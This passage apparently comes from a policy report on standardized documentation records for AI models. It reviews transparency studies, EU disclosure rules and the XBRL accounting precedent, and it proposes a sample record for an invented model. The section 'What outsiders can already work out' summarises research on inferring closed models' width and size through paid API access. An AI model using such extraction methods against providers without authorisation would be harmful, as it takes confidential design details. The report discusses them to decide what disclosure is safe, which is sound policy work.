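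The average for those nine companies also combines large gains and large losses. IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed, which a change of indicators cannot explain. AI21 Labs had reported training an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier but later stopped naming one.

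The four indicators most relevant to a model record cover the model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, the models it was derived from, and the time and computation it needs for a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. They may still have published some of this information. A company earned the point for basic properties only if it disclosed the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, so one that left out only the size got no credit. But the G7 agencies suggest size and architecture for the "properties" field, and none of the six had disclosed enough to fill it in properly.

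All six keep their flagship models' weights secret. Developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points and developers of closed models 35, but IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for the whole difference. The three best-known open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, scored 32, 31 and 26, all below the closed developers' average. They released files that anyone can measure, but withheld most of the information that can't be found in them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition requires.

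Who a company sells to seems to matter more than whether its weights are open. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore asks more questions. Writer, which sells to businesses and keeps its weights secret, scored 72. It published how much computation it used for training and what its model cost to build, so a company can keep its weights secret and still disclose other information. The group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, so this evidence is only suggestive.

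Companies also disclose more when researchers ask them. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Some of that gap must reflect which companies were willing to take part. But after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified or added information on 19 indicators on average, and scores rose by nearly 10 points. Some disclosed for the first time how they protect their weights from theft.

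A voluntary survey does little to make reluctant companies answer, though. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary, for not disclosing 27 of the 100 indicators. Google left out 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them, including the risk that competitors could combine several figures to work out its methods.

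Records also go out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about changes to a model after its release. They averaged 44.4% of the available points, with scores ranging from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Of the seven companies it covered that host other developers' models, six met three of four criteria. The main gaps were in reporting changes to the original model and alterations such as *quantization*, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Without such reports, customers can detect these changes only by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy.

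### The EU's questions, answered in public

The German study *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) took most of its questions from the EU's mostly confidential Model Documentation Form, whereas the Index uses its own. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, a company that advises German public bodies on AI. Between March and May 2026 they searched developers' websites, model cards and technical papers for answers about 39 models from 13 developers.

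They asked 20 questions based on the form and one about whether the developer had signed the EU's code of practice. A clear answer earned two points and a partial one earned one, so the maximum was 42. The models scored between 18 and 38. The fuller results that Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) give in *MÖVE* put the mean at 26.9 and show how much depended on the subject:

| Subject | Mean score |
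|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 97.0% |
| Model identification | 93.6% |
| Distribution and access | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 48.4% |
| Computation and energy | 11.5% |

Developers had published nothing about the energy used to train 33 of the 39 models. They had fully documented how they selected and prepared the data for only seven.

The study measures how much of the form a public body can fill in for itself when it chooses a model. A low score is not evidence that a developer broke the law. The questions cover what the AI Office can request in confidence, and the form doesn't oblige anyone to publish the answers, so a developer could have a complete form ready for the AI Office and still score zero on energy. Many of the models also predate August 2025, which gives their developers until August 2027 to comply.

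The German study's 97% for architecture differs from the six zeros in the Index mostly because the samples differ. Nearly all the models in the German study have public weights, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only proprietary models with undisclosed parameter counts. The study also scored more generously, giving some credit for partial answers. For a secret model such as Larch 2, the Index is the better guide to what developers disclose voluntarily.

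The high figure for identification, 93.6%, needs a similar caution because it does not show how many developers publish a hash. It includes authenticity, the field closest to a commitment, and Dalerci and colleagues gave full marks for that field when other evidence clearly served the purpose. They did so because requiring a published hash would have penalized whole types of release, and it is a fair way to compare developers' efforts.

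The scoring involved a good deal of judgment. One researcher did most of it by hand, a second scored a subset, and an automated agent then scored everything separately. The agent's scores at first differed from the manual scores on 27.4% of the 819 answers, and still differed on 16.2% after the team revised both the scores and the instructions. A gap of one or two points between models therefore means little.

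Companies that had signed the code of practice scored only marginally higher than those that hadn't, and signing itself earned two points. Signatories did better mostly at describing intended uses and deployment, not data or energy. In the Index, signatories led by 11.2 points, but by only about 4 without IBM. The code appeared in July 2025, after the companies had prepared their Index reports, so it can't have caused that lead. Neither result shows that the code has failed, because it is mainly meant to get information to officials and business customers.

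The larger version of Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative designed with the AI Act in mind, had the highest score in the German study, 38. The lowest score, 18, went to a version of Mistral's Mixtral that another group, Nous Research, had trained further. Dalerci and colleagues point out that such a model can keep the original's abilities but lose its documentation. A machine-readable link to the original model's record, like the `ancestors` list in CycloneDX, would solve part of that problem with little effort.

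### Training-data summaries before the fines

The public summary of training data is a better test of what a legal duty changes, because the AI Act requires developers to publish it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, about halfway between those two dates.

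They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, for the models SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labeled as a summary. Summaries were not yet due for older models, but several of the large companies had released newer models. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

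At the same time, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had posted summaries under California's less demanding AB 2013. The two laws differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of enforcement, but the California summaries show that these three companies will publish something about their data under at least one law.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether each gave both the developer's name and contact details. On transparency, the four labeled summaries scored from 82.5% for SmolLM3 to 92.9% for Apertus, while Phi-4's document scored 33.3%. Under the template's question about whether the developer trained on public datasets, Microsoft had written that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

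The score measures how well a developer filled in the template, so a developer can score high without revealing much. Bria scored 87.0%, but it used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The sample is also tiny, and developers who publish early, without the threat of a fine, are probably more conscientious than most.

The template made the work harder. It is a six-page word-processing document that asks for many answers in prose, so a program can't easily extract individual facts from a completed copy, even though the file format is open. Even developers who followed the template produced documents with different structures. The law also doesn't require developers to publish the summaries in one place, so Blankvoort and colleagues had to search websites, model pages and technical papers, and may have missed some. A register with one address per model would have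 removed that uncertainty.

### Model pages on Hugging Face

The possibility of fines has had little visible effect on Hugging Face so far. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covers about 4.2 million description pages for models, datasets and demonstration apps, collected in September 2026, a month after the fines became possible. Only 1,394 of them, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act.

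That figure is far too low to be a compliance rate, because most of the pages don't describe general-purpose models and a developer can document a model fully without naming the law. In 1,129 cases, a page that mentioned the law stated that the project complied or that somebody, often the user, was responsible for complying. These statements were usually a sentence or a paragraph long and seldom explained how the developer had complied. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want such statements to point at least to the sections of documentation that meet each requirement.

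Some developers had misunderstood the law. One claimed that its model was exempt because training had used fewer than 10²³ operations. That number comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act sets no such threshold for general-purpose models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face could check automatically whether a page needs a compliance section and offer a template. The site is well placed to do this because it already controls the form that developers fill in. Developers leave much of that form blank. Earlier research cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a machine-readable license on only 37.8% of models.

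Even when developers document a model, programs have trouble finding the information because section names vary so much. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model pages on Hugging Face and the documentation of five leading models, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, and even license information appeared under eight. They recommend that developers also publish their documentation as JSON with a common set of fields.

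Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models judge the public documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, although it had tied for last in the Index with 14 points out of 100. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score in the Atlas, and training data only 15%. In the Index, about a third of the points concern the data, computation and other resources that went into the model, and xAI earned almost none of those. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on which fields a score counts, and a legislature makes the same kind of choice when it lists required fields.

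### XBRL in company accounts

Company accounts once had a similar problem. Investors could read any public company's annual report, but a program that compared thousands of reports had to handle different layouts and different names for the same figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, responded by requiring a structured format, starting with the largest companies in 2009 and extending to the rest by 2011.

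The format is XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language. It is an open format based on XML, and companies attach a tag from a public list to each figure. An invented company's profit could be:

```
<us-gaap:NetIncomeLoss contextRef="FY2025"
    unitRef="USD" decimals="-6">412000000</us-gaap:NetIncomeLoss>
```

The tag identifies the figure as net income under US accounting rules. The other entries point to the financial year and the currency, and `decimals="-6"` means the company rounded it to the nearest million.

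The first filings had many errors. *Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first round from about 400 large companies and found that in about a quarter of the filings, some figures did not add up to their totals, partly because of wrong plus and minus signs. *XBRL Mandate* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) studied 4,532 filings with a total of 4,260 errors and found that the number of errors per filing fell as a company made more filings.

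Companies also made up their own tags, which the rules allow when no standard tag fits. In *Flex or Break?* (2011), Debreceny and colleagues judged 40% of a sample of these custom tags unnecessary because the official list already had an equivalent. A custom tag is valid, but a program comparing companies won't recognize it. Free-text fields in an AI record would probably cause more trouble, because AI has no official vocabulary as mature as the one for accounts.

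The evidence on cost is weaker. A survey by the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, put the average cost of XBRL reporting for small companies in 2017 at about $5,500 a year, about 45% less than three years earlier. The institute helped develop XBRL, so it was not neutral, but the fall is plausible because software increasingly handles the task. For a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run, the cost of formatting a record would be negligible. Finding out where old training data came from could cost much more, and the XBRL figures don't help estimate that cost.

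Investors were slow to use the data. Harris and Morsfield (2012), in a study at Columbia University, reported that fewer than 10% of the investors they surveyed used it. *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that in the first year, the gap between buying and selling prices around annual reports widened for the companies that had to use XBRL, and small trades declined. This was probably because investors with better software gained an advantage and others became wary of trading with them.

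Later results were more encouraging. *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) found that small investment firms began to respond more strongly, relative to large ones, to the news in annual reports. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that the benefits spread once more people had suitable tools. If a legislature required AI records, low use in the first year or two would not prove them useless.

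Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more figures in the notes to their accounts once they had to tag those notes in detail, apparently because tagging makes figures easier for outsiders to find and compare. AI developers might instead disclose less, since many of them regard their figures as secrets.

### What accounting has and AI lacks

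Several of these lessons apply to AI records with little change. Errors that break an arithmetical rule are easy to find, whether in a balance sheet or in the training figures on the EU's form. Developers would probably make many mistakes at first and fewer later. The SEC also publishes all the filings on one website, which spares readers the kind of search that Blankvoort and colleagues had to make.

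But XBRL changed the form of information that companies already had to publish, such as their profits. AI developers often do not publish the figures at all, and a compulsory format would not change that unless the law also named the fields they must fill in. The EU's summary shows that even with a legal duty to publish, the largest companies may publish little until the duty can be enforced.

US accounting rules also specify in great detail what counts as net income, but no comparable rules specify what to include in a model's training computation. One developer might report only the final run, and another might add the experiments that led up to it. Both could fill in the same field honestly, yet comparing their figures would be misleading. The Index therefore treats the final run and the earlier experiments as separate indicators.

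The most important difference is that an independent auditor examines a public company's annual accounts. The auditor can inspect invoices and ask the company's bank to confirm its balance. The EU expects auditors to check its listed companies' XBRL tags too, but the US doesn't require this, which may help explain the early errors. Even without that check, a reader who doubts a tag can compare it with the audited figure in the same report, whereas there is no audited figure for Northfield's parameter count.

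An AI auditor could copy part of the method by asking a cloud company to confirm how much computing power it had sold to a developer, as a bank confirms a balance. However, seven of the nine companies in the Index that disclosed their source of computing power used their own machines, so there would often be no outside supplier to ask. The auditor would then need the developer's logs, and someone would have to check that they were complete.

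## What each field would reveal, and a record that could be published

A figure that helps an auditor may help a competitor just as much, so lawmakers have to consider what each field would reveal before making it compulsory. Publishing the checkpoint's header would disclose most of the model's design, even though the header contains no weights.

### From shapes to running costs

The *width* of a transformer is how many numbers it uses to represent each token as the token passes from layer to layer. A standard layer consists mainly of six large tensors. Four of them relate each token to the others, and each of these has width × width weights. The other two expand the representation to four times the width and shrink it back, so each has 4 × width² weights. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the square of the width. For a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers:

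```
one layer:    12 × 4,096²       =   201,326,592
32 layers:    32 × 201,326,592  = 6,442,450,944
```

The model has about 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that table adds another 131 million. Someone with the whole header could count the parameters from the tensor shapes without using the formula. But the formula lets readers estimate the model's size even if the developer publishes only the width and the number of layers.

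At two bytes per weight, this model needs about 13 gigabytes of memory, and it performs about 13 billion operations for each token. A rival who knows what chips cost can estimate what the developer spends on an answer and compare that with the price. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) suggests that developers may hide parameter counts for this reason.

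Size is a weaker guide to computation for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The header would normally show how many groups of weights ("experts") the model has, but a separate configuration file usually sets how many it uses per token. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, so a reader who knew only the total would overestimate the computation more than twentyfold.

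Even the number of tensors can reveal how many layers a model has. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 399 tensors in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 443 in the 14-billion version. Each layer in these models has 11 tensors, and three more are outside the layers. The smaller model therefore has (399 − 3) ÷ 11 = 36 layers, and the larger one has 40.

Tensor names add details that the shapes leave open. A typical name might be:

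```
model.layers.31.mlp.experts.7.up_proj.weight
```

Programmers usually count from zero, so this model has at least 32 layers and at least eight experts per layer. A name that starts with `vision` would suggest a separate part for processing images. Developers who build on an open-weight model also tend to keep its names, which can help identify the original model.

Northfield could rename its tensors `t0001`, `t0002` and so on, but their shapes would still hint at the model's origin. One Qwen3 tensor in the tests by Zhu and colleagues has the shape 151,936 × 1,024. The first number is the size of the vocabulary table and the second is the model's width. Few developers would arrive at 151,936 by chance, so the same number in Larch 2's header would suggest that Northfield had started from a Qwen model or borrowed its vocabulary.

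### What outsiders can already work out

A developer gives up less by publishing a fact that competitors can find out anyway. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that some of this information was available through ordinary paid access. For less than $20, they found the widths of two OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figure and asked them not to publish it.

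Carlini and colleagues saw no harm in publishing the widths of ada and babbage because OpenAI had already retired both models. A model's dimensions apparently become less sensitive once its developer stops selling it. A publishing rule could therefore accept a range while a model is in service and require the exact figure after the developer retires it.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, to block the method or make it more expensive. The method had relied on *log-probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to a word, and on a setting that let users make chosen words more or less likely. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have since removed that setting and now give the log-probability only of the word the model picked. Some models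 don't give even that. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

These restrictions have made estimates more expensive and less precise, but still possible. Ellis and colleagues tested a newer method on 32 open-weight models, using one log-probability per word and the time the model took to respond. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and exact for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%, provided the width was already accurate. For models with billions of parameters, the method needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost at least $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

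Other methods need only the text of the answers. Nikolić measured how well models predict the next word in famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland*, because larger models memorize more of them. This gives a minimum size, such as 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. All 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study were at least as large as their minimum, but some were far larger. One model with a trillion parameters also had a minimum of 111 billion, so GPT-5.4 could be much larger than its minimum.

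*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count by asking it about obscure facts, which it has to store in its weights because it cannot work them out by reasoning. The method was calibrated on 93 open-weight models, and its 90% interval spans about a factor of three in each direction. For an estimate of 70 billion parameters, that interval runs from about 23 to 210 billion.

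Li also found a way to detect related models without access to their weights. Two models that give the same wrong answers about rare facts probably share some training. The test distinguishes models with a common base from models trained separately. A developer who withholds a parent model's name therefore can't be sure it will stay secret.

Competitors can roughly estimate a closed model's size but not its exact dimensions. A published range of 50 to 100 billion parameters, like the one in the EU's form, would be narrower than Li's interval, so they would learn something new from it. But the running cost would still be uncertain by a factor of two, and they would not learn the model's width or depth.

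Outsiders could also test a published range. If Northfield stated 50 to 100 billion and estimates from several methods were at least 400 billion, customers would have good reason to ask for an explanation. A low estimate would be weaker evidence, because a model can score badly if its developer trained it to refuse the test questions or to forget famous texts.

### CryptoTensors and its readable header

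Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors for developers who want to give customers a model file that no one else can use. It keeps the layout of a safetensors file but encrypts each tensor's data with a separate random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. Authorized users can get the master key from the developer or from a server that first checks whether they meet the developer's conditions.

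The tensors' names, shapes, number types and positions stay readable, because programs need them to load one tensor without reading the whole file. The header also gains four entries: the location of the keys, the information needed to decrypt each tensor, the rules for who may do so, and a digital signature that protects the header from tampering. An ordinary safetensors program can still open the file, but the weights it reads will be meaningless.

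Anyone who obtained an encrypted copy of Larch 2 could therefore calculate its parameter count in seconds, and Northfield would be giving away the information it most wants to keep from rivals. This would not matter to a hospital that had fine-tuned an open-weight model on its patients' records, because the original model's design is already public. CryptoTensors shows that a file can hold both a readable, signed description and secret weights, but a closed developer would want to choose what the description includes.

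A record should give the hash of the unencrypted files. The program picks new random encryption keys each time, so saving the same weights twice produces two encrypted files with different hashes, and readers comparing those might think the model had changed.

A developer can also encrypt only some tensors. If Northfield had taken an open-weight model and changed only a few of its tensors, it could encrypt those and leave the rest readable. Anyone with the file could then confirm the parent model by comparing the readable tensors with the public ones. This would not work if further training had changed nearly every tensor, as it often does.

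### Which fields to publish

The table sorts 16 fields into four treatments. "Supervisor" means a public authority that must keep the information confidential, such as the EU's AI Office. An asterisk marks a treatment that is this report's judgment rather than a source's recommendation.

| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and release date | Publish exactly | Users need to know which model answered them |
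| Companies that trained the model | Publish exactly | Customers need to know whom to contact about a flaw |
| License | Publish exactly | Customers have to read the terms anyway |
| Input and output types, context length | Publish exactly | Developers advertise these, and customers can test them |
| Parent models | Publish exactly* | A flaw in one model may affect its descendants, and Li's test can expose family ties anyway |
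| Main public datasets | Publish exactly | The EU's public summary already requires them |
| Test results, with the tester's name and access | Publish exactly* | A score means little without knowing who tested the model and how |
| Number of parameters | Range* | Outsiders can estimate it roughly, but the exact figure helps rivals calculate costs |
| Number of training tokens | Range* | The exact figure would help rivals copy the training plan |
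| Computation used for training | Range* | An exact figure could reveal the parameter count |
| Weights | Commitment | A hash shows whether the model has changed without revealing it |
| Tensor names and shapes | Commitment* | They disclose the design, but an auditor may need to check them later |
| Complete list of data sources | Supervisor* | It could help attackers and rivals, but someone should be able to search it |
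| Filtering method and training settings | Supervisor* | They are among the developer's most valuable secrets |
| Energy used for training | Supervisor* | Combined with the type of chip, it reveals the computation |
| Details of security controls | Supervisor* | They could help an attacker get around the safeguards |

Parent models are the entry most open to dispute, because many companies consider lineage a trade secret. Northfield could publish a commitment instead of the parent's name, but then a customer who learned of a flaw in Larch 1 would not know that Larch 2 came from it. Customers need the name to trace flaws, and a developer has less to lose from naming a parent than from publishing its training method.

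The security entry departs from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose examples for the record include input and output filters and defenses against *prompt injection* (hidden instructions in text that a model reads). Naming the kinds of defense is probably harmless. Only the exact rules of a filter should go to the supervisor, because they are more useful to an attacker than to a customer.

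The ranges for parameters, tokens and operations have to be chosen together, or a reader could combine them to recover a hidden figure, as with the EU's graded form. At six operations per parameter per token, 50 to 100 billion parameters and 3 to 10 trillion tokens imply between about 0.9 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Publishing "10²⁴ to 10²⁵" as the range for operations therefore reveals almost nothing more.

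A commitment to the header needs extra protection because headers are easy to guess. Ellis and colleagues note that widths are almost always multiples of powers of two, so their method rounds to a multiple of 128. There are only 128 such widths up to 16,384, which gives 25,600 combinations with depths from 1 to 200 layers. Someone who had guessed the tensor names and other settings could generate a header for each combination, hash them all within minutes and look for a match.

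Northfield can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the header before hashing it, as with the hidden parts of a hash tree. The weights don't need one, because nobody can guess 70 billion numbers. When Northfield retires Larch 2, it could publish the header and the random number, and anyone could check them against the old commitment. This would show that Northfield hadn't altered the header since release, but only someone with the checkpoint could confirm that the header belonged to it.

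### A sample record for Larch 2

A public record that follows the table could look like this, with shortened hashes and an invented test result:

```
{ "record": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "date": "2026-09-03",
    "author": "Northfield",
    "made": "when the weights were saved" },
  "model": {
    "name": "Larch 2",
    "version": "2.1",
    "released": "2026-09-03",
    "producers": ["Northfield"],
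    "license": "commercial; weights not released",
    "input": ["text", "image"],
    "output": ["text"],
    "context_tokens": 128000 },
  "ranges": {
    "parameters": [5e10, 1e11],
    "training_tokens": [3e12, 1e13],
    "training_operations": [1e24, 1e25] },
  "commitments": {
    "weights_sha256": "a91c...",
    "header_sha256_with_secret": "03d7..." },
  "parents": [
    { "name": "Larch 1",
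      "version": "1.4",
      "weights_sha256": "7be2..." } ],
  "public_datasets": ["Common Crawl"],
  "tests": [
    { "subject": "urgent medical symptoms",
      "correct": "361 of 400",
      "tester": "outside auditor",
      "access": "questions and answers only" } ],
  "unknown": {
    "fields": ["image_caption_authors"],
    "reason": "supplier kept no list" },
  "withheld": {
    "fields": ["all_data_sources",
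               "filtering_and_training_settings",
               "training_energy",
               "security_details"],
    "reason": "trade secrets and security",
    "available_to": "EU AI Office" } }
```

`5e10` is a common way to write 5 × 10¹⁰ in a data file. The two lists at the end follow CISA's distinction between facts the author lacks and facts the author is withholding. Northfield can't name the people who wrote its image captions, even to an official. It knows how it filtered its data but has chosen not to publish the method.

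A schema could require each compulsory field to appear exactly once, either with a value or in one of the two lists. A program would then reject a record that silently left out the parent models. If Northfield had trained Larch 2 from scratch, it would include an empty list of parents rather than omit the field. The schema could also forbid certain fields, such as the weights' hash, from appearing under `withheld`.

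The `made` entry is a version of CISA's "generation context", the stage at which the author produced the record. A hash that Northfield computed while saving the model is better evidence than one computed two years later from a copy that might have changed.

The record includes Larch 1 even though Northfield never released it. The EU's form would let the company enter "N/A" instead. Larch 1's hash is useful only to an auditor who later receives both checkpoints.

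Northfield also needs a way to find the record that belongs to a given checkpoint. It can't put the file's hash inside the file, because writing it there would change the hash. Instead, the file can contain the record's identifier and the record can contain the file's hash. The optional `__metadata__` entry described in Hugging Face's *safetensors* is suitable for this:

```
"__metadata__": { "record_id": "northfield/larch-2/2.1" }
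```

### What the developer has to do at each release

Northfield would have five tasks every time it released a model:

1. Compute the hashes while saving the weights.
2. Record the parent's name, version and hash, and the datasets used since.
3. Fill in the remaining fields and sign the record.
4. Issue a new version after any change to the weights.
5. Keep the old records and everything needed to check them.

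Hashing should take minutes. Zhu and colleagues did not time it, but they timed encryption, which also processes every byte. Saving the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 77 seconds, or 150 with encryption and signing. At that rate, the extra work for Larch 2 would take less than three minutes. For one tensor they examined more closely, copying data in memory took up most of the extra time, so a program that copied less could be faster.

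Recording the parent's hash is also easy if Northfield does it when the training program loads Larch 1, which the program must do anyway before training the model further. Listing the datasets takes more care, because employees may add or remove data during training.

The best available estimate of the human work comes from *AIBOM Fields Explained*, by the software company Redwerk. Redwerk estimates that tools most teams already use can fill in 27 of the G7's 50 elements, and that the other 23 need human judgment. It classifies the elements by whole cluster, and it can reach 27 only by counting all 13 model elements as automatic. One of those is the model's description, which includes known limitations that a person has to write, so the true share of manual work is probably higher. The sample record is much shorter than the G7 list, but Northfield would still have to prepare the withheld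 information for officials.

Signing adds little work if Northfield already signs its software, since CISA advises authors to use their existing tools and keys. Whoever approves the signature should also have authority to delay a release if the entries are wrong.

Corrections to a record and updates to a model need separate version numbers. Under CISA's rules, a record has its own version, separate from that of the product it describes. CISA also expects authors to correct errors promptly. If Northfield corrected a mistake about the context length, it would issue record 1.1 for the same Larch 2.1. If it changed the weights, it would release Larch 2.2 with a new record 1.0. Readers could then tell whether Northfield had corrected the record or changed the model.

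A compressed copy of a model also has different weights. If Northfield trains Larch 2 at high precision but serves customers a smaller version, the record should include that version's hash. A new safety filter changes what customers see without changing the weights, so its date belongs in a record of the whole product. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists a separate timestamp for the system.

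Northfield has to keep the old checkpoints and the secret random numbers as well as the records. At two bytes per weight, each version of Larch 2 takes up 140 gigabytes. With weekly updates, a year's versions would need about 7.3 terabytes, which would fit on the single 10-terabyte hard disk that Zhu and colleagues used for their tests. If Northfield deleted a checkpoint, the hash would still be public, but nobody could check the record against that version of the model again.
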